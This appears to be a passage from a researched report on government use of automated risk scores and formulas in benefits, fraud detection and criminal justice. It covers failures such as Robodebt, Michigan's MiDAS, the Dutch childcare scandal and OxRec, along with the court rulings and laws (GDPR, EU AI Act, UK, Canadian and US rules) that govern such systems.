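The reply is correct only if the agency uses the model to find the same amount of fraud with fewer checks. In that case, even the group that the model selects most is better off. If the agency runs the same number of checks, it finds nearly three times as much fraud, but over 200 more honest non-UK nationals are checked than under random selection. DWP plans to add up to 3,000 staff to its counter-fraud teams, so it is unlikely to run fewer checks.

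### A new model for choosing reviews

On 22 October 2026 a minister told Parliament that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). An MP had asked how many claims such models had referred and what the results were for each group, but the minister gave no figures.

Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a model to help choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews. DWP said staff would make all the decisions, while researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants. Both statements can be true, because a review is officially a check that the payment is right. *Targeted Case Review*, a page by the British advice charity Welfare Benefits Unit, explains that a review can also find that someone is getting too little.

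The distinction may not matter much to a claimant. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a woman whom DWP reviewed repeatedly although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. This is one case, and nothing suggests that a model selected her, but it shows that a review can do far more harm than delaying a loan by a day.

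The new model could also affect public spending far more than the advances model, which has saved less than £2 million a year. Universal Credit overpayments came to £6.7 billion in 2025–26, or 8.5% of what DWP spent on the benefit.

DWP can test this model better than it could test the one for advances. Schofield acknowledged that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure fraud on advances. But each year it checks a random sample of claims across Universal Credit to estimate fraud and error. DWP could run the new model on those claims and, before using it widely, publish how often its flags are right, how many wrong payments it misses, and whether either figure differs between groups.

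## What official inquiries found when systems failed

An official inquiry can often demand internal emails and legal advice and question the people who wrote them, while journalists and campaigners can examine only the records that an agency releases, deliberately or by accident. An inquiry can therefore establish who knew about a fault and what they did next, which no test of a model can reveal. Australia's Royal Commission into Robodebt obtained more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

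Official inquiries are expensive, so governments mostly keep them for disasters. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, gives a budget of about A$30 million. Because inquiries mostly examine disasters, their findings can't show how common failure is. Suppose governments run 1,000 scoring and matching systems, and the ten worst lead to inquiries. All ten inquiries will find serious faults, whether the other 990 systems work well or half of them are broken. If all ten agencies had ignored their lawyers, it would also be hard to tell whether that contributed to the failures without knowing how many agencies with sound systems had done the same.

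### Robodebt's income averaging

Under Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used automated income averaging, not machine learning, to claim back benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, explains the method. A computer divided a person's annual earnings, taken from tax records, equally among the year's 26 fortnights. If the result for a fortnight was higher than the earnings the person had reported, the department invited them to send evidence that they had reported correctly. If they failed to show this, the department demanded repayment.

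Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no earnings. Her annual total is A$13,000, so the computer assumes that she earned A$500 every fortnight. If claimants can earn A$150 a fortnight before their benefit falls, and lose 50 cents for each dollar above that, the computer finds an overpayment for each fortnight on benefits of

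(500 − 150) × 0.5 = A$175

Over 13 fortnights this creates a debt of A$2,275, although she owes nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount all year, and they are the least likely to need benefits between jobs.

Robodebt wrongly treated a gap between tax and benefit records as a debt unless the claimant could disprove it. Such a gap was a fair reason to ask questions, and Gilman notes that staff used to review these discrepancies. The debts went back as far as 2010–11, so someone contacted in 2016 might have needed payslips from a job they had left five years earlier.

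According to Gilman, more than 526,000 people received automated debt notices. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or nearly A$2,000 each. It puts the 2020 settlement with victims at A$1.2 billion, while Gilman puts it at about A$1.8 billion, perhaps because the two count cancelled debts differently. The scheme was supposed to save billions, but Gilman estimates that it cost the government a net A$2.37 billion.

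Some people took out loans or used their retirement savings to pay, and Gilman cites at least three known suicides. The Royal Commission called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). It also found that fraud accounted for less than 0.1% of cases, although ministers had given the public a very different impression.

### The warnings about Robodebt

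Staff had doubts about the plan from the start. In 2014 an assistant director at Human Services objected that nobody had tested it with policy staff, lawyers or outsiders. Her director agreed but felt short of time, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. That November an official at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, wrote that averaging did not comply with the law, which required income to be assessed fortnight by fortnight.

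Social Services also had legal advice against averaging. It never gave this advice to Human Services, according to the commissioner's summary, reported by SBS. But the legal magazine LSJ reports that Social Services repeatedly told Human Services in early 2015 that the plan might need new legislation.

On 25 March 2015 a cabinet committee approved the scheme as part of one of 51 budget proposals from the same portfolio. The proposal did not mention averaging or the legal obstacle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while the departments were preparing the proposal.

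After public criticism, the department paused the scheme in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that another official, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled this investigation. The Royal Commission had found that she failed to mention the 2014 legal advice at a meeting with the Ombudsman's staff. When the Ombudsman did receive the advice, it came with an explanation, which she knew to be false, that the department had since changed its plans for averaging. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme met legal requirements, and the scheme resumed. It continued for more than two years, until the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful.

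A watchdog that depends on an agency for its evidence can make a bad scheme look safer. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman and that the Ombudsman have stronger powers to obtain information.

Claimants who appealed had more success, but only in their own cases. Numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging without stopping the scheme, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The Royal Commission wanted the benefits agency to tell senior officials about such rulings and the tribunal to publish the important ones. Lawyers Weekly reports that the commission also criticised government lawyers for a "remarkably passive approach".

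Nearly three years after the Royal Commission referred six people for investigation, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that the other four had not. They included Scott Morrison, the minister who had authorised work on the plan, and Kathryn Campbell, a former head of Human Services. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because courts could not use key admissions from its investigation as evidence.

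One of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations was that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language and let independent experts examine the rules behind them. More than three years later, the Ombudsman found that the public still lacked an adequate explanation of how Australia's aged-care formula produced its results.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan had made a similar averaging mistake before Robodebt began. In October 2013 its unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a $47 million computer system. Gilman explains that it spread people's earnings for each quarter evenly over the weeks. Suppose a man earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the quarter's other eight weeks. The software would calculate that he earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, so his honest reports of no earnings would look false. If the agency had paid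 him $300 a week, it could demand $2,400 back, plus a penalty of up to 400%, or $9,600.

When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Because it searched six years of claims, many of the people it questioned no longer used their accounts. The agency did not email, write or phone to alert them. If they didn't answer, the software automatically recorded fraud.

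Failing to answer a question is not evidence of fraud if the person never saw it. Suppose 10,000 honest people and 200 cheats receive a questionnaire, and half of each group have stopped checking their accounts. Software that treats a missing reply as fraud will record fraud by 5,000 honest people and 100 cheats. Michigan's claimants had 30 days to appeal a fraud finding, but most learned of it too late, and more than 90% of calls to the agency's helpline went unanswered.

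Michigan used MiDAS to accuse more than 40,000 people of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. A state review of more than 22,000 fraud findings later concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. Gilman's sources disagree about whether the agency or Michigan's Auditor General carried out this review. The 93% figure can't be applied to everyone accused. Gilman cites a 2017 news report that the state reversed 44,000 fraud cases, or about 70%, which suggests that the findings in the first review were wrong more often than the rest. Some of the people cleared of fraud may have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

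The harm to individuals is harder to count. Gilman puts the number of bankruptcies at more than 1,000 in one place and more than 11,000 in another, and neither figure shows how many people would have gone bankrupt anyway after losing their jobs.

The agency had laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators, when it introduced MiDAS. Meanwhile, its income from penalties rose from $3 million a year to $69 million. By 2014, judges who heard appeals were complaining about the agency's evidence. The *Detroit Free Press* later reported that agency managers had complained about these judges to a senior official in the hearings system, who pressured the judges who were most critical.

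Michigan stopped the automatic fraud findings in 2015, under pressure from the federal government, a lawsuit and the press. It later refunded $20.8 million, dropped criminal charges against 186 people and passed a law requiring human involvement in fraud decisions. A class action against the agency ended in a $20 million settlement in 2024. Another settlement, of $55 million for people who had to repay money before the agency resolved their appeals, was awaiting final approval in April 2025. In a separate case, two contractors paid a total of $180,000, less than half a percent of what MiDAS cost, and the courts dismissed the claims against state officials.

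### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority pays a childcare benefit that covers up to 90% of a poorer family's costs. In 2013 it adopted an automated system to look for fraud. According to Gilman, the system associated low income and minority ethnic background with higher risk and took dual nationality into account. She cites an estimate that people of foreign descent were 3.52 times as likely as others to be singled out, though that ratio doesn't show how often the suspicions were right. In 94% of cases, the government could not produce evidence that the parents had intended to do wrong.

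Much of the harm came from the all-or-nothing repayment rule that officials applied after the system had selected a family, so even a perfectly accurate risk model would have exposed families to demands far out of proportion to their mistakes. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 and the benefit covers €9,000, but the parents can prove they paid only €800 of the remaining €1,000. Under a proportional rule, officials would accept costs of €9,800, reduce the benefit to €8,820 and ask for €180 back. Under an all-or-nothing rule, they would demand the full €9,000.

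Parents had to prove their innocence but could not find out why they were under suspicion or which documents were missing. A parliamentary inquiry criticised officials' basic mistrust, which came from an assumption that 80% of recipients were cheating. To see how much this assumption matters, suppose a missing receipt is five times as common among cheats as among honest parents. If 2% of parents cheat, a missing receipt raises the chance that a parent is cheating to about 9%, but an official who assumes that 80% cheat will put it at about 95%.

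Dutch authorities accused as many as 30,000 parents and took more than 1,600 children from affected families into foster care. Officials hid how the system worked and misled Parliament. The privacy regulator later fined the tax authority over its use of personal data. The government resigned in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte returned to power after an election two months later. Victims were promised up to €30,000 each, but Gilman reports that the payments were delayed while families' debts kept growing.

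### OxRec's swapped formulas

A serious error can also go unnoticed for years. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a February 2026 report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), examined OxRec, a risk score that probation staff used about 43,500 times a year. OxRec uses 13 facts about a person to estimate their chance of reoffending within two years, which it rates as low, medium or high. Staff considered the result when they advised prosecutors, judges and prisons, including on early release.

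The inspectorate found that the software had been wrong since the service started using OxRec in 2018. It swapped two formulas, using the one for prisoners on people who were not in prison and vice versa. This made prisoners appear less risky than the designers intended, and other people more risky. The weight for drug problems was also wrong, at 0.512 instead of 0.571.

The service had left out two facts that the original formula used. It dropped migration background to avoid direct discrimination, but instead of recalculating the other weights, it gave everybody 30.75% of the weight for having a migration background, matching the share of Swedish prisoners in the original data who had one. This may give a reasonable average for a group, but it gives the wrong figure for each person in it. Staff also could not record a severe mental illness, so the software treated everyone as having none.

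To estimate the effect of these faults, the inspectorate ran every possible combination of answers through both the faulty calculation and the intended one. For reoffending of any kind, the faulty version put 14.4% of combinations in too low a band and 6.7% in too high a band. For violent reoffending, about 6% were in the wrong band. Some combinations are common and others may never occur, so these percentages are not shares of real people. Yet in its press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), the inspectorate said the risk was wrongly assessed in about a quarter of recommendations, which the simulation cannot show.

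The intended bands may not have been very accurate either. The weights came from data on people imprisoned in Sweden between 2001 and 2009, and the Dutch service defined 11 of the 13 facts differently. For example, it counted volunteering and looking after children as work. OxRec's AUC was 0.75 in Sweden but 0.68 in a test on Dutch cases.

Human oversight did not expose the swapped formulas. Staff reached the same conclusion as OxRec in 78% of cases, although nobody knows how often they would have done so without seeing the score. They had heard in a training podcast that their own judgment was no more reliable than tossing a coin. They could not see the weights, and the software displayed the score just before they gave their final assessment.

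OxRec's formula had been public all along. Outsiders can check whether a published formula is sensible, but the formula alone doesn't show whether an agency's software follows it. The inspectorate found the mistakes by examining the code and recommended checking the software again after every change.

In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec's neighbourhood score could lead to discrimination by acting as a stand-in for ethnicity. The service dismissed the warning, replying that the score changed a person's result by only 0–2% on average. The inspectorate considered this small effect a reason to doubt the score's value, because an agency needs a substantial gain in accuracy to justify using a fact so closely linked to ethnicity.

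The probation service corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025 and paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). During the pause, staff rely on structured judgment and checks by colleagues, and the service plans to bring the score back after making improvements. The responsible minister said that nobody can now establish whether the faulty scores changed any advice, let alone a court's decision. The government therefore can't identify people who may have spent longer in prison because of a wrong score.

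### Why the errors lasted for years

| System | What the software did | What managers did | Who had to justify what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Spread annual earnings over 26 fortnights | Disregarded legal warnings | Claimants had to prove their past earnings |
| MiDAS | Averaged earnings and treated silence as fraud | Laid off nearly all the fraud investigators | Claimants had to appeal within 30 days |
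| Dutch childcare benefits | Linked fraud risk to minority background | Demanded whole benefits back | Parents had to prove their innocence |
| OxRec | Used the wrong formulas | Did not test the software properly | Staff had to give reasons for an override |

Robodebt and MiDAS both relied on fixed rules, so a better predictive model would not have fixed them. Even OxRec's status as AI is disputed. The inspectorate considers it a high-risk AI system under European law, while the probation service had concluded that it was not AI because it does not keep learning. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) use it to explore the boundary between classical statistics and AI in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* Safeguards that apply only to AI could therefore miss systems that do just as much damage.

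In the three benefit cases, the agency could easily make a mistake, but the person accused had to correct it. Mistakes could even look like successes in the agency's accounts. Suppose an agency sends 1,000 people false demands for A$2,000 each, and 700 pay because they are frightened or have lost their records. The accounts will show A$1.4 million recovered and no dispute in 70% of cases, just as they would if those 700 people had owed the money.

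OxRec brought in no money, but its errors were still hard to see. If a prisoner with a low score reoffends, that may look like bad luck, since even an accurate tool will sometimes be wrong. Probation staff also often never learn whether the people they assess reoffend.

People had warned about all four systems or challenged their results, although the warning about OxRec concerned discrimination, not the swapped formulas. An agency that stopped work after every objection would never introduce a system, and warnings look clearer in hindsight because inquiries focus on the ones that proved right.

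Simple checks would have revealed the errors in both systems without anyone having to decide whose warning to believe. If 93% of MiDAS's fraud findings were wrong, a random sample of 20 would have contained about 19 mistakes. OxRec's errors affected every prediction, at least slightly, so calculating a few scores by hand from the published formula would probably have exposed them before the service used the software on anyone.

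## What courts and laws require

An inquiry usually starts after the harm is done, but people can go to court while an agency is still using a score on them. Judges mostly avoid deciding whether a formula is good. They ask what the agency had to give the person, such as a reason, a document or a human decision, and whether it did.

### Reasons for a cut in benefits

The US Constitution bars the government from taking a person's liberty or property without "due process of law", meaning a fair procedure. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that an agency must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it held that the government could stop disability benefits before holding a hearing, and set out the test that courts still use. A court weighs what the person stands to lose, how likely the current procedure is to cause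 mistakes, how far a better procedure would prevent them, and what that procedure would cost the government.

Suppose an agency writes to 3,000 people a year to tell them their new budgets, but gives no reasons. Adding reasons would cost $25 a letter, or $75,000 a year. If the reasons helped 60 more people show that their budgets were each $4,000 too low, those people would gain $240,000 in total. Judges rarely compare these costs and benefits in figures, but the comparison favours explanations when a formula makes many mistakes and its results are cheap to explain.

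Idaho sets an annual budget for each adult with a developmental disability who gets care at home instead of in an institution. In 2011 it cut some of these budgets, by as much as 42% according to a complaint quoted by Courthouse News Service. The state gave people their new figures without explaining them. The ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that took up the case, says in *ACLU Seeks Statewide Due Process Protections* that the state at first called its formula a "trade secret".

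*K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a decision of the US District Court for the District of Idaho, describes how the formula worked. An assessor ticked boxes about needs such as feeding and using the toilet, and software added or subtracted a sum for each answer. One woman's budget started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which made $30,167.94 before it adjusted for her other answers.

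The state had started with 3,512 records but could use only 733 (21%) to build the formula. Many of the others had missing data or impossible figures, such as a budget of $24 million. The state argued that 733 records were enough for statistical purposes, but they were not a random sample, because a change in record-keeping had left one region underrepresented.

State staff estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of people too little, which would be 360 to 540 of about 3,600 participants. The state replied that people on average spent less than their budgets. Both claims can be true, because if 85 of every 100 people get $2,000 more than they need and the other 15 get $8,000 too little, the average budget is still $500 too high. Before the state abolished the option to ask for a human to reconsider the result, 62% of reconsidered budgets went up.

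Idaho lost largely because people had no realistic way to correct these mistakes. Staff could raise a budget only for "health and safety", which nobody had defined, and they did not explain refusals. About 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and nobody was paid specifically to help them appeal. The court ordered the state to write down its standards, give reasons and find each person a competent helper before confirming a cut. It also held that the formula was unreliable enough to violate due process, but left the two sides to agree on how to improve and test it.

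By then the case had lasted more than four years, and the court awarded the claimants about $400,000 in lawyers' fees. Few people who depend on a care budget could pay for such a case themselves.

Arkansas lost for a narrower reason. Nurses there used to assess how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. In January 2016 the state switched to a formula, after the federal government approved its programme on the understanding that it would use an objective tool, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. The formula sorted people into groups by diagnosis and answers about their needs. Most could get fewer than 40 hours a week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The claimants said their hours had fallen by an average of 43%, according to Justia's case summary,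 *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the seven claimants, and in May 2018 a lower court barred the state from using the formula to set anyone's hours. The state had broken its own rules on consulting the public because its notice did not explain the nature and significance of the change. The lower court did not decide whether the formula gave people enough care, and the state could have brought it back after a proper notice. The state later proposed instead to scrap the formula and estimate how many minutes of help people needed, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Agencies late to get Medicaid proposals*.

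Gilman argues that hearings can't deal with the harm from automated systems, because each hearing considers one person, the remedy often comes years later, and a claimant can't challenge a secret formula. The Idaho case supports the point about delay. But the claimants there sued on behalf of everyone in the programme, so the court could examine the formula as well as individual budgets.

Prisoners seeking parole have a weaker claim to due process than people who already receive a benefit. In *Greenholtz v. Nebraska Penal Inmates* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that the mere possibility of parole does not create a right to it, although a statute that promises release under certain conditions can. A law such as Louisiana's, which only narrows the chance of parole, is therefore harder to challenge on due process grounds.

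### Seeing the formula

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and a COMPAS report that rated him high risk on every scale. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, partly because Northpointe would not reveal how COMPAS weighed the facts about him.

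In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's challenge to the use of a risk score in his sentencing (*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, published by FindLaw). The court reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in his report, argue that other facts made the score wrong, and see everything about the score that the judge had seen. It also found that the judge had enough other reasons for the sentence.

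The court ruled that judges may not use the COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that the score may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. Each report must include a warning to the judge that the method is secret, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies have raised concerns about how it scores minority offenders, and that it needs constant monitoring.

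These safeguards are weak. The warnings don't specify how much a judge should discount the score, and a judge who let the score decide the outcome could still list other reasons. Checking the answers is also of limited use without knowing how much each one counts, as Glenn Rodríguez found when he spotted a mistake in his COMPAS form in New York.

After Idaho disclosed its formula, claimants could see how many dollars each answer was worth, but they could not use the assessor's question booklet as evidence at a hearing. The booklet's publisher argued that copying would damage its business and that people could prepare their answers if they knew the questions. The court took these concerns seriously but gave more weight to the risk of error, since assessors copied scores by hand from page to page and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. It suggested showing each person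 only the relevant pages, under an order protecting the publisher's material.

This is a better compromise than the one in *Loomis*, because a person needs both the answers and the weights to prove that a score is wrong. It also takes account of the best argument for secrecy, that people will game the formula. Someone who wants a bigger care budget could exaggerate how much help they need with dressing. Gaming is much less of a worry with COMPAS, which relies largely on criminal history, because defendants can't change how often police have arrested them. The remaining reason for secrecy is the company's fear of competitors. Nguyen and colleagues cite Wexler's argument that courts can deal with this by ordering disclosure to the defence under strict confidentiality.

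An agency that loses a ruling over one secret tool can still buy another. Idaho turned to the Supports Intensity Scale, an assessment whose owner treated the user's manual as proprietary. In 2023 a federal judge again refused to let the state keep its methods secret (ACLU of Idaho, 2023). The judge said the state could look for a tool without such restrictions, according to Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023). Twenty other states and the District of Columbia were using the same assessment.

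### A tool that works for the person's group

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences in Canada, objected to psychological and statistical tools that prison officials used to judge his risk. The tools' designers had relied mostly on data about non-Indigenous people. The law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure its information about prisoners is accurate.

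In *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), seven judges of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the prison service had broken this law. The service had known about the concerns for years but kept using the tools without checking that they worked for Indigenous prisoners. Ewert did not have to prove that his own scores were wrong. This matters because a prisoner could hardly run a validation study, while the service has the records to do so.

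A dissenting opinion argued that "information" meant facts about a prisoner, such as whether he had been in a fight, and that the service only had to record test results correctly. That reading would let officials base a decision on a meaningless score as long as they copied it accurately. But the dissent was right that the majority's approach gave Ewert little immediate benefit. The court declared that the service had broken the law, but it rejected his claims under Canada's constitutional charter of rights and left him to challenge any particular decision separately. Validation might not help him either. It could show that a tool overstates Indigenous prisoners' risk, but it could also show that the tool understates it, as the US review of PATTERN did for Native Americans.

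American law gives people less protection against unequal results. Nguyen and colleagues point to *Washington v. Davis* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court held that a law does not violate the constitutional right to equal protection merely because it affects one race more than another. A person suing generally has to show that the government intended to discriminate. The racial gap in tax audits would be hard to challenge on this ground because the IRS did not use race to select returns.

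A person who proves discrimination may still have to repay a debt. In *Case 6* (Zußner, 2026), lawyers from several countries consider a hypothetical case in which a biased fraud model flags a man who then can't prove that he was unemployed while claiming benefits. The German contributors think he would still have to repay the money, because he could not claim a right to keep it on the grounds that other people had escaped a check. The Chinese contributor thinks the government would have to show that the model did not discriminate unfairly, and that a court could cancel the repayment demand if the government failed to do so.

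Zußner, writing about Austria, thinks that the man would have no right to see the model's code, but that a campaign group could ask how many citizens and how many foreigners the model had flagged.

### Limits on combining records

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine records from several agencies and identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* reports that pilot projects ran for nearly a decade without a specific legal basis. Parliament passed a law authorising the system in 2014 without meaningful debate and despite objections from the privacy regulator, and several legislators later had trouble remembering their involvement.

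In February 2020 The Hague District Court held that the SyRI law violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020)). The court accepted that the state had good reason to fight fraud and could use new technology to do it. But the state would not disclose SyRI's risk model or indicators, arguing that people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. It also had no duty to tell people when the system had produced a report on them. The court concluded that nobody could check whether the intrusion was justified or whether the system discriminated.

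The state's secrecy therefore counted against it, although the court did not require it to publish every detail. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. The ruling applied only to the SyRI legislation, so it did not stop the tax authority's separate system for childcare benefits.

### A human decision and an explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to face decisions made solely by automated means if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. A government can authorise such decisions by law if it provides suitable safeguards. A separate EU directive sets a similar rule for prisons and probation services dealing with criminal sentences.

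Agencies have often avoided Article 22 by having an official make the final decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice made this harder. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA calculated her credit score. The court held that calculating a score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have attributed the decision to the lender, which could not have explained the score.

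How far this applies to fraud scores depends on what counts as a decision. An agency can argue that a score only selects someone for a check, and that the check has no legal effect until an official finds an overpayment. Claimants can answer that the check itself may delay their payments or force them to produce years of documents. The Dutch court similarly found that a SyRI risk report significantly affected a person's private life even if no investigation followed.

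People subject to automated decisions can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2025 the Court of Justice explained what this means in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of her credit score. The court held that the agency had to explain how it had actually used her data, in terms she could understand. Telling her how different facts would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. If the agency believed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the material to a regulator or court, which would decide what the customer could see.

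This kind of explanation would have helped Rodríguez, but it causes more problems in fraud detection. If an agency told a thief that two recent changes of address had triggered a check, he would use one address next time. The GDPR lets governments restrict access rights to protect tax and social security systems, but only as far as necessary and proportionate.

French law also entitles people to learn the rules and main features of an algorithm used in a decision about them. Maximilien Lanna, who covers France in the comparison where Zußner covers Austria, notes that authorities can withhold material if releasing it would make offences harder to detect. The commission that oversees access to official documents has applied this exception to fraud prevention. France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, has questioned how much humans are really involved in partly automated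 decisions and how much people learn from the explanations.

### The challenge to France's benefit score

The score used by CNAF, the French family benefits agency, is now before the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court. Fifteen organisations filed the case on 15 October 2024. CNAF had not answered their request to withdraw the score, and French law treats that silence as a refusal. They argue that the score violates data protection law and the ban on discrimination. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) says that ten more organisations joined in January 2026. It reports that CNAF analyses data on more than 32 million people each month and calculates over 13 million scores, and that receiving disability benefits can raise a score.

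That month, the trade union federation Solidaires wrote in *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* that the exchange of written arguments was about to close and that it expected a hearing in the spring. The court had not yet ruled.

CNAF had meanwhile introduced a new model and published its programs and weights. According to a brief by La Quadrature du Net (2026), the model covers two years of a claimant's records. It uses one formula to score the months in which CNAF used its system for collecting monthly income data and another to score the remaining months, then combines the results. CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) presents the publication as part of a wider ethical policy that includes a committee and a charter.

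The publication weakens the argument that a fraud score can work only if it is secret. It also lets outsiders run the current model on invented families, but they can't tell how often it is right without the results of CNAF's checks.

CNAF stresses that the score helps staff decide whom to check, and CNAF (2026) says staff also find cases through reports from other bodies and inconsistencies in the records. But in November 2025, members of its own ethics group warned of a "real risk" that a court would treat the process as an automated decision, despite human involvement, if it found that the score was decisive, according to the group's minutes (CNAF). Members also thought the agency would struggle to avoid a debate about choosing cases at random instead.

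### The EU AI Act

Lawsuits usually begin after an agency has started using a score. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets requirements that developers and agencies must meet beforehand, but its rules vary widely depending on what the score is used for.

| Use | Treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| Deciding who qualifies for essential benefits, or reducing, stopping or reclaiming them | High-risk |
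| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Banned since February 2025 |
| Assessing the risk of reoffending from a wider range of evidence | High-risk |
| Choosing returns for ordinary tax audits | Not listed as high-risk |

Developers of high-risk systems must test them, control the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. Public bodies that use these systems must assess the effects on people's rights and register the use in an EU database. The public can't see the entries for law enforcement systems, including those that produce reoffending scores. People also gain a right to an explanation of decisions based on most high-risk systems.

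These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as deciding benefit claims and predicting reoffending. Public authorities have until August 2030 under the Act to make older high-risk systems comply.

Lawyers disagree about whether the rules cover fraud scores. Leonardo Parona, who wrote the section on EU law in the same comparison as Zußner, argues that a model that flags suspected benefit fraud is exempt because it only prepares for a human assessment and because the Act excludes fraud detection. Both reasons look weak. The exemption for preparatory work does not apply to systems that profile people, as a fraud score normally does. The Act's list of high-risk uses exempts the detection of financial fraud in its entry on credit scoring, not in its entry on benefits.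 An agency could still argue that choosing whom to check is different from deciding whether to stop a benefit, and courts have not settled that question.

A clearer gap is that the Act generally excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would probably not have applied to Robodebt's income averaging.

### Britain, Canada and the United States

Britain inherited Article 22 from the EU but loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now automate significant decisions in more circumstances, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and ask for human intervention. These safeguards apply only to decisions made without "meaningful" human involvement, so DWP can argue that they don't cover a claim that an employee has examined. To dispute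 that, a claimant would need to know how much time and information the employee had.

Since 2024 government policy has also required central departments to publish records of algorithms that significantly affect decisions about the public. DWP published an incomplete record for the Universal Credit advances model more than three years after it first disclosed its use of machine learning. The policy allows exemptions, and a claimant can't get a decision cancelled just because a record is late or incomplete.

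Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment before they use a system and to publish the results. Departments fill out a questionnaire that covers, for example, whether the system affects access to services and whether people can appeal. Their answers produce a score that puts the system in one of four levels, and higher levels require stronger safeguards.

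Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, studied how this works for a system that sorts visa applications by risk. They compared the immigration department's published impact assessment and a published review by outside experts with applicants' discussions on the online forum Reddit. Applicants still relied on each other's experiences to guess why officials had refused them or kept them waiting. People who post on a forum may be unusually frustrated, so the study can't show how many applicants feel this way. But it does show that a department can publish the required documents without giving applicants the explanation they want, because an impact assessment doesn't explain individual decisions.

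In April 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on US federal agencies' use of AI. It defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects. Agencies had a year to put safeguards in place for such uses, including testing, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way for people to appeal where appropriate. Senior officials can waive some of these requirements, and the guidance creates no rights that a person can enforce in court.

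Federal agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI uses, although GAO found that the IRS's was incomplete. The guidance doesn't bind state governments, which run most American parole boards, unemployment agencies and home-care programmes. People harmed by a state formula therefore have to rely on state law or on a constitutional claim like the one that took years to win in Idaho.
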